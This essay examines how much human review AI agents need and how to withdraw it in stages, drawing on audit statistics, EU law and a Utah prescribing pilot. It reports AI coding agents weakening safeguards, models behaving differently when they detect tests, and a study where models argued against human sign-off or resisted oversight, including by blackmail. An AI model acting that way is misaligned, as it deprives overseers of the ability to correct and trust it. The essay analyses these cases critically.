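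Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for about three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they object that the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to build because they make products more useful. The case should therefore state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

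They also doubt that severe harm takes much stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, ordinary controls let through one bad change that nobody was trying to hide. (By the reviewers' own definition, severe harm starts at $1 billion in losses, so Knight Capital's loss doesn't qualify, though it would be severe enough for most companies.)

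DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, and that sabotage would be harder to get past people who were looking for it. That is a fair reply for a small team that suspects its AI, but a weaker one for a large company where staff approve hundreds of changes a day and expect nearly all of them to be fine. The reviewers also point out that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm even if the AI has no hidden aims, which DeepMind's argument about stealth does not address.

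### When every copy makes the same mistake

The CrowdStrike failure was so large because millions of computers ran the same update. Copies of an AI model similarly share the same faults. But a firm's employees have different training, habits and blind spots, so they rarely all make the same mistake on the same day.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each doing one job a day. On one day in 1,000, something unusual, such as an oddly formatted date, makes every copy fail. That averages one failure a day, but the failures come 1,000 at a time, about once every three years. If 1,000 employees did the same jobs and each independently failed on one day in 1,000, the average would be the same, but the failures would come in ones and twos, and their manager would learn about them in the first week.

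The agents' record would also make them look much more reliable than they are. The company has a 69% chance of getting through the first year without a failure, which would give it a record of 365,000 jobs with no errors. If it treated the jobs as independent, it would estimate an error rate below about 8 in a million, when the true rate is 1,000 in a million.

If harms simply add up, reviewing a job is worth the same whether failures are spread out or happen together. The timing matters a great deal, however, to a company that could survive one failure a day but not 1,000 at once, or that has only enough staff to repair a few at a time.

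On the other hand, shared mistakes are easier to notice once they start. A reviewer who checks ten jobs a day and catches half the errors in them has a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one on a day when every copy fails, and can then stop all the copies. When errors are independent, checking a small sample stops only the few errors it includes. This protection depends on the failures being slow enough for someone to intervene. The Knight Capital episode took 45 minutes, so a daily check would have found the loss only after it happened.

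A fault can also spread from an agent to the systems that check it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how a model now in use might weaken a company's safeguards, deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and leave a gap that a later model exploits. Something like the first step has already happened at OpenAI, where two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes's account of the company's October 2026 incident report. After such a change, a record may show fewer errors only because the system for flagging them has stopped working.

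### People also behave better when someone is watching

A defender of less review can reply that people fail selectively too. Most people drive more carefully in a driving test than in everyday driving. A bookkeeper with a clean ten-year record may have been embezzling for five of those years. People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, as Bainbridge expected of operators who had to take over a failing plant. Employers know this and still let experienced staff work without constant approval, so it seems unfair to demand more of an AI.

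DeepMind's safety case relied on a comparison between AI and employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, and that an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to sabotage it. Outside reviewers found no case studies or data supporting this argument and called it an intuitive analogy.

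The reply does show that the mere possibility of selective error is not a reason to review an AI more than a person. The likelihood of such error matters, and employers have much better information about it for people. Centuries of audits, court cases and insurance claims give a rough idea of how often trusted employees commit fraud and what tends to prevent it. One bookkeeper's dishonesty also does not make every other bookkeeper in the firm dishonest. AI agents have no comparable history, and their developers replace them every few months.

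Researchers can give an AI the same job many times and change one detail each time, which they could never do with a person. Suppose they prepare 1,000 pairs of otherwise identical jobs, in which one version contains signs of a test and the other looks like real work. If the agent makes ten errors, all in the realistic versions, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of that result would be 1 in 1,024 if errors were equally likely in both versions. Researchers can test the effect of stakes in the same way, by changing only how much money an account contains.

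If an agent fails because a job is unfamiliar, its errors should become more frequent as jobs get less familiar, whether or not there are signs of a test. The errors also shouldn't consistently favor any particular outcome. If an agent's mistakes keep giving it wider access, or keep making its work look more complete than it is, random error becomes a less plausible explanation.

A paired test that finds no difference is less conclusive than one that does. The "realistic" versions may still contain some clue that they are tests, which the agent notices and the researchers don't, and it would then behave well in both versions. Rabanser and colleagues did not set out to test an agent's values, so their measures do not solve this problem either. They note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

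### A model's case against human sign-off

An agent can also use its own record to argue for less review. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained models on different sets of principles and tested how they responded to losing some of their independence. Each model played an assistant at a fictional organisation. In some tests, another AI playing a manager or other authority pressed the assistant to give something up, such as acting without human approval. In others, the assistant read staff emails about a planned change, such as a new approval step. One model cited its 99.1% agreement rate to argue against human sign-off.

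Here the system under review is arguing for less review, and the number doesn't support its argument. Even if the 99.1% agreement rate were real, it would not show whether the other 0.9% were trivial disagreements or most of the high-stakes decisions. It also would not show that the decisions were right, since people may have approved them without looking. A company that wants to know whether an agent still needs sign-off should calculate the error rate from its own records of the actions in question.

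The experiment is weak evidence about how commercial agents would behave. Del Pinal and colleagues trained some models on principles drawn from Aristotle that stress autonomy and self-worth, and these models resisted such changes significantly more than models trained to be subordinate to people. In the email test, the score counted both blackmail and a polite request to reconsider as acting against the decision, though many managers would welcome such a request from an employee.

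The results suggest that developers can influence how readily a model accepts review. However, the subordinate models, which resisted least, were also the most willing to help users with harmful requests such as spreading misinformation or breaking the law. Training an agent to accept every human decision may therefore reduce its resistance to review but leave reviewers with more harmful actions to catch.

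## Which reasons for human review remain when errors are rare?

Some objections to letting an AI act alone would apply even if it never made mistakes. People have given at least four reasons to keep a human reviewer in that case, and only some of them require a person to check every action.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

When a decision harms someone, there should be a person or organisation that can explain it, take the blame and put it right. An AI can't pay compensation or lose its job, so on this view a human has to be accountable for what it does.

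However, people can be held responsible for actions they never checked. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statement. Although no employee had approved the statement, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible in 2024 and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

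Accountability therefore requires a named person with the power to decide where to use the system and when to stop it, and records good enough to explain a decision months later. Neither requires anyone to approve each action. Compensation is a poor remedy for a death or a ruined firm, but that concern is about the size of the loss rather than who is accountable for it.

### A hearing for the person affected

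Suppose an AI refuses someone's claim for a disability benefit. Many people think the claimant should be able to put their case to a human who can change the result. One reason is that the AI may have made an error because the file was missing something the claimant knows, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed appointment. But defenders of a human hearing would want one even if the refusal followed the rules. They think an official who can cut off a person's income should have to listen to that person, and that no set of rules can foresee every case that deserves an exception.

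The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision and suggested a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. His position has some force, because a hurried official may not really listen, and a claimant might reasonably prefer a correct payment to a sympathetic refusal. But it doesn't address the case of a claimant who accepts that the rules were applied correctly and wants to plead for an exception.

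That claimant needs a hearing, which is different from an official's signature on every refusal. Say an official has eight hours to sign 200 refusals, or 2.4 minutes for each. If the office drops the signatures and 5% of claimants ask for a hearing, the same official can give each of those ten people 48 minutes. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter may never ask for a hearing. An appeal also comes too late for someone who loses their home while waiting. An office can deal with both problems by making appeals very easy and continuing payments until the hearing, without going back to signing every refusal.

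European law takes a similar approach, though with a stricter starting point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
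- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, which a benefits office would normally rely on, the safeguards depend on that law. Article 22 does not mention error rates, so a company can't avoid it by showing that its AI is more accurate than its staff.

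A company can't easily avoid this rule by having a person sign off on each decision. European data protection authorities have advised that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

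The European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22 in November 2025, but the member states' first compromise text apparently dropped the restructuring, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. As of 22 October 2026, the member states had agreed on their position but the European Parliament had not, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

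### The right to make the choice

Some decisions belong to particular people because a law, a vote or a contract gave them the power to decide. In 2013 a judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could consider such scores if the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

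Even if COMPAS predicted perfectly who would reoffend, it would have no authority to imprison anyone, because the public gave that power to judges, who are accountable to the public through appeals and, in Wisconsin, elections. Similarly, the preamble to the EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges but leaves the final decision to humans.

This is the only one of the four reasons that can require a person in every case, and it requires more than review. A judge who approves a sentence written by a program has checked the program's work, but has arguably not done the judging. But legislatures can choose to delegate. Many countries fine speeding drivers on the evidence of automatic cameras and give a hearing only to those who dispute the fine. Few people think this usurps the role of the courts, because the legislature authorised it, the penalty is small and the driver can object. So legitimacy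 depends on who approved the delegation and how much power it transferred. A legislature may delegate more because an AI is reliable, but the legislature still has to make that decision.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Suppose a software company's agent can spend a week of computing time either fixing a bug that annoys thousands of free users or building a feature for one large customer. The company's five directors understand the facts equally well, but three prefer the fix and two prefer the feature. If the agent sides with the majority, two directors will still think it chose wrongly. Improving the agent won't change that, because the directors disagree about what the company is for.

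Neither the error rate, p, nor the claim that the agent is more reliable than people has a clear meaning here. But the directors don't need to review every allocation, because they can set the priority themselves, for instance by ruling that faults affecting more than 1,000 users come first. Whether the agent follows that rule is then a factual question with an ordinary error rate.

Rules cannot cover every case. A fault might affect only 50 users but expose their medical records, a situation the directors never considered. The agent then has to recognise that this requires a new choice between values and bring that choice to the directors. That ability matters more than a low error rate on settled questions, and it is harder to test because the directors may never hear about a choice the agent made for them.

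### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used to decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

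Under the same article, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which are roughly the p and L of the break-even formula. A more reliable system could therefore justify lighter oversight, while one with more autonomy may need heavier oversight at the same error rate. However reliable the system is, people must be able to oversee it, though Article 14 does not generally require them to review each output.

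The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately checked and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule applies however accurate the system is. But its main purpose is probably still to catch errors, so it is better seen as a fixed precaution against a serious error than as a fifth reason for review.

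None of these duties applies yet. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the amendment keeps the law's main provisions and risk-based approach.

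### A signature without scrutiny

Policies that call for human oversight can make matters worse if the oversight is ineffective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. It also argues that the policies give governments false confidence to adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected.

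In the COMPAS ruling, one of Green's cases, the court had doubts about the program but allowed its use because a judge would weigh the score, without evidence that judges can do this well. Another case is the Austrian employment service, which planned to sort jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work. The model scored women lower than otherwise similar men, and the service defended it partly on the grounds that counsellors would have the final say. Giving them the final say would not have changed the model or the decision to spend less on people with poor prospects.

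Green's second criticism is that such policies shift blame. A counsellor who accepts a bad score officially made the decision, even though they didn't choose the system or set the caseload and may have had only a few minutes for the file. The agency that bought the system and the company that built it had the most power over the decision, but they can point to the counsellor's signature to avoid answering for it.

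*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values that oversight can promote, and counts it as a benefit that people trust an AI more if they know a human is involved. A further problem with relying on this trust is that, if people respond to the human's presence, a reviewer who reads nothing could win it just as well.

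More recent work supports part of Green's criticism. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that simply gave them the answer. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola, a social psychologist, calls the resulting oversight "procedural theater". The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for the effect, but the effect is consistent with the low catch rates in the studies of AI agents.

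### Is the role at fault, or the requirement?

Defenders of human review can reply that these criticisms apply to badly designed jobs rather than to human review itself. Gaube and colleagues argue that the illusion of control arises when an organisation gives people responsibility but no means of preventing harm. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. Spatola also wants to keep human review, but would have agencies test whether officials can still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and whether they can overrule it when they are under pressure. The AI Act partly adopts this approach by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

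The reply is right that a useless signature doesn't show that all human involvement is useless. A hearing officer with 48 minutes, an open mind and the claimant in the room is in a far better position to review a case than an official with 2.4 minutes and a recommendation on a screen. But if a rule accepts any signature, an agency has no reason to pay for the hearing officer and will usually choose the cheaper option.

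Green's proposal deals with this by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review and approve the justification. Green calls this institutional oversight. It would suit the Austrian case well, because the main dispute there was over how to treat jobseekers with poor prospects, which no individual counsellor could settle. The process would be slow, and an agency could still produce flattering evidence, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system.

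### What greater reliability changes

As errors become rarer, the case for accountability weakens only in that there are fewer failures to answer for. Someone must still explain correct decisions that cause harm, such as a justified refusal of a loan. The case for a hearing weakens more, because hearings serve partly to correct mistakes, but a claimant who wants an exception has as strong a case for a hearing as before. Greater reliability does not weaken a judge's claim to pass sentence or directors' claim to set their company's priorities.

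Disputes about values may even become more prominent as errors become rarer. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 complaints a year, of which 900 concern factual mistakes and 100 object to a rule, such as counting a partner's income against the claimant. If a better AI makes a tenth as many factual mistakes, 90 complaints about mistakes remain alongside all 100 objections to the rule, which grow from a tenth of the complaints to more than half. The AI followed the rule correctly in those 100 cases, so checking them more carefully would not help, and whoever made the rule would need to reconsider it.

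## How can review be withdrawn in stages while reliability is still being measured?

Where the purpose of review is to catch errors, reviewers stop some of them and also produce the record from which the company estimates the error rate. If the company stops reviewing because the record is good, it can no longer measure that rate. The agent could get worse a month later, and nobody would know until a customer complained. But reviewing everything just to maintain the record would not reduce the reviewers' work.

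Random audits let the company keep measuring reliability while it reviews less, though they stop very few errors. The company lets most actions go ahead unreviewed and has someone thoroughly examine a few chosen at random.

### What 300 audits a week can show

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and the company audits 300 of them at random. If the auditors find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% by the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 audits without an error, which is ten weeks at this rate. If a quick approval takes one minute and an audit takes ten, approving every action would take about 167 hours a week, while the audits take 50.

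The bound depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the share of actions they cover. If the company expands to 100,000 actions a week, 300 audits still give a bound of 1%, so the number of audits does not have to grow with the amount of work.

The company has to wait longer when the stakes are higher. If it audits 300 actions a week and finds no errors, it would need three weeks to show that the error rate is below break-even for the $1,000 actions in the earlier example, and about 23 weeks for $10,000 actions. For $1 million actions it would need about 44 years, even if the agent took enough of them to fill all 300 audits each week.

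These figures assume that auditors catch every error and that the system doesn't change. If auditors catch only half of the errors, a week in which they find none supports an upper bound of 2% on the error rate, and reaching 0.1% takes twenty weeks. If the developer updates the model in week six, the audit results from the first five weeks come from a different agent.

Auditors also have to choose actions at random. If they pick the cases that look interesting, or skip the long ones, they will get a misleading error rate. They should ideally draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor its user can take more care over the actions to be checked. Because the audit covers real work, it can also reveal errors that an agent makes only outside tests, provided that the auditors can recognise them.

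Since a simple random sample would include very few high-stakes actions, the company has to sample each kind of action separately. If a kind of action happens only 20 times a week, the company may as well check every instance.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Under selective review, a person checks only the actions whose estimated risk is above the break-even rate. The idea comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a machine should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. The machine should decline whenever its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less of being right. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when its best answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

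This is the factory inspection rule applied to each case instead of a whole batch. Like that rule, it assumes a perfect inspector, because the loss for a declined case is always c, however well the person who takes it over performs.

An error in the machine's estimated chance of being right matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold for review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

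Selective review therefore works only if the system's confidence is usually lower when the system is wrong, a property Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Otherwise the reviewer receives an essentially random selection. For a $1 million action, the confidence would have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000, and no one should expect a language model's stated confidence to do that. It makes more sense to select such actions for review based on what they do.

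### Equal accuracy, unequal review

*READY or Not*, which Scale AI published in September 2026, turns selective review into a pass-or-fail test for agents. A company that wants to use an agent sets a target for how often the agent and its reviewers together must get the work right. It finds the cheapest review policy that meets the target on one set of cases, then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. The policy passes only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target.

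*READY or Not* applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical-audit cases. Each case asked about a patient's record, for instance whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. The policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The study used half of the cases to choose the threshold and the other half to test it.

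On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of the test cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy does not show which system needs less review.

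The exact size of the gap is less informative. A policy can use only the confidence levels that a system states, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated so few that it could pass only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the most informative confidence, but it still needed review for 61.9% of cases because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. When a correct answer also had to come from a sound procedure, the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrowed, with Sonnet 5 at 41.6% and GPT-5.4 at 46.9%.

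On unseen cases, GLM-5.2 seemed to reach 76.2% with only 10.9% review, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, only 46% of policies passed on unseen cases when the researchers chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half of the cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

A target of 76% is also very low. By the published figures, about 16% of the unreviewed Sonnet 5 answers were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept. The study supports the method more than it supports using any of these systems.

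### The reviewer that nobody tested

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no policy could get more than 90% right overall. When they assumed 80% instead, Sonnet 5 needed review for 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 68.8%, while nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to a person.

Under READY, a worse reviewer leads to more review, because READY fixes the target and requires enough review to meet it. In the break-even formula, by contrast, a worse reviewer makes review less worthwhile. A company that sets a fixed target should therefore check whether better reviewers would cost less than more review.

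The 90% may be optimistic, because the reviewer gets the harder cases. Judging from the published figures, both systems were right on about 55% of the cases they sent on. A reviewer who corrected half of the errors and introduced none would raise that to about 78%. Sonnet 5's policy would still pass, since it needs reviewers who are right at least 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would fail because it needs 81%.

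The researchers also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the system's confidence. This slightly reduced average review, from 53.0% to 48.9%, because indeterminate answers were wrong much more often than the others. The researchers had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A simple rule based on the type of case can be as useful as the system's confidence, though it stops working if that type becomes easier for the system.

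### Estimating cost and reliability step by step

In READY's clinical test, review happens after the work is finished. For a process with many steps, a company also has to decide which steps should wait for a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows how to estimate this from a company's existing records, before the company has an agent.

They used a multinational's log of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment, with about 1.6 million recorded events. They sorted the events into 668 situations by the current activity, the type and value of the purchase, and whether a person or a program was handling it. For each situation, they counted what happened next. An agent would have to stop for a person if the situation had occurred fewer than 50 times, the value at stake was too high, or the next step was too unpredictable.

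The measure of unpredictability was entropy, where 2 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely next steps. With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps could run without review, but only 49.6% of purchases could do so from start to finish. Lowering the limit to 1.5 bits reduced those shares to 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of purchases.

The same counts give the cost of review:

Expected cost per purchase = (cost of an unreviewed step × average number of steps) + (extra cost of a reviewed step × average number of reviewed steps)

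To measure reliability, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent that always took the most common next step in the earliest 80% of purchases, and tested it on the rest. With the 1.5-bit limit, people handled 3.02 steps per purchase, and 55.6% of purchases finished without an unreviewed mistake. Loosening the limit to 2.25 bits reduced these figures to 1.90 steps and 45.2%. If each reviewed step costs an extra $2, the looser limit would save $2.24 per purchase, but about ten fewer purchases in every 100 would finish without an unreviewed mistake. It would therefore save money overall only if each of those failures cost less than about $22.

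The simulation is weak evidence of how well a real agent would do, because it counted any step that differed from the historical record as a mistake, even if that step might have been just as good, and it assumed that people were always right. The method is useful, though, for finding the steps that matter most. In the later purchases, 33 situations accounted for 13.4% of the decisions, but 69.1% of the purchases passed through at least one of them. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could start by gathering better evidence about those 33 situations.

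### From full review to audits

A company could combine these methods into three stages and apply the stages separately to each kind of action. An agent might then be at the audit stage for editing documents while a person still approves all its payments.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Reasons to go back | What people still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | None | Not applicable | Every action |
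| Selective review | A frozen policy that met its target on unseen cases, with a measured catch rate for the reviewers | A new model, tool or type of task; a serious failure; a fall in the catch rate | Every action above the break-even rate, and a random sample of the rest |
| Audit only | Enough random audits of unreviewed actions to put the error rate below break-even | The same, or more errors in the audits than the accepted rate would explain | A random sample, and every high-stakes action that nobody can undo |

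The random sample in the selective stage is easy to forget, but without it the company would learn only about actions the agent was unsure of, and the agent's confident mistakes would never appear in the record.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes similar levels for AI that writes, defends and attacks software. Its most important criterion is whether an action can be reversed. An agent may block a suspicious internet address without asking if the block expires automatically, but a person should approve changes to the code that checks passwords. People keep some decisions at every level, including whether to replace the model, switch off a safeguard or widen the agent's own limits.

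Ghanem also predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve each one, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. A small sample can't catch more errors directly. Auditing 3% of actions catches at most 3% of the errors, while even the tired testers in Anthropic's trial stopped about 5% of dangerous commands. The prediction is more plausible if the company finds and fixes the cause of each error it catches, because one audit can then prevent many later errors.

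### When to go back

A change to the system is the clearest reason to return to an earlier stage. Under READY's rules, a company that changes only its target or its assumptions about reviewers can recalculate from the saved results. If it changes the model, the tools or the mix of work, it has to run the agent again and repeat the test. The company can put a new type of task under full review while familiar work continues as before.

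After a serious failure, that kind of action should stop immediately, even if the statistics are incomplete. The repaired agent then has to qualify again, as a new version would. Some returns to human review can be automatic, as when Claude Code hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks.

The rule for responding to small errors should allow for chance. If the company has accepted an error rate of 0.1%, 300 audits a week will find at least one error in about a quarter of weeks, so returning to the previous stage of review after every error would be an overreaction. If the company instead went back only after two or more errors in the same week, chance alone would trigger a return about twice a year. If the true error rate rose to 1%, there would be an 80% chance of triggering a return in the first week.

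Restoring review also requires people who can do it. The 167 hours of weekly approvals in the example are full-time work for about four people, who may have moved to other jobs by the time the company needs them. If it can't replace them quickly, it has to slow the agent down until the remaining reviewers can keep up. The company should plan how it would restore review before the first stage ends, because without a plan it will be tempted to explain away the warning signs.

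### Are the remaining reviewers paying attention?

An audit that finds no errors may mean that the agent made none or that the auditors missed them. Seeded errors help tell which, and they can also give reviewers a reason to look. Suppose the company hides 50 known errors among its audits over ten weeks, and the auditors find 40. Their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% range from 66% to 90%. If they found no real errors in 3,000 audits, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 0.125%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if they caught every error.

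Ghanem recommends tracking this catch rate over time and comparing how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often it is known to err. If reviewers never overrule an agent that makes mistakes, they aren't really reviewing its work.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own. Ghanem proposes checking this by dividing the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. If the auditors miss 20% of the planted errors but 60% of the agent's, the ratio is 3. Their catch rate for the agent's errors is then 40%, which raises the bound to 0.25%. To calculate the ratio, the company needs some agent errors that were found another way, such as through complaints, so it should record those too.

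### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying a staged withdrawal of review in medicine. Under a 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible. The system may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

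For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Healthesystems and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describe physicians checking the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they go to the pharmacy, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample. If the checks found no errors, 1,000 of them would bound the error rate at 0.3%, while 100 would bound it only at 3%.

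The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has begun an independent review. These percentages don't give an error rate, because a physician may request more information even when the AI hasn't made an error. Finding no errors in 250 patients would only put an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate.

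One of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would be reasonable if the system is too cautious, but it would change the system partway through the measurement. The additional approvals would be in cases that the AI would not have approved before, and the record of its approvals so far gives no evidence about those cases.

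The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is strong against a plan that reviews an initial group of patients and then stops, but weaker against random audits that continue for as long as the system is in use. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This problem would be harder for audits to catch, because each renewal could look correct when checked against the patient's file. The audit would also have to follow some patients over time and examine them again.
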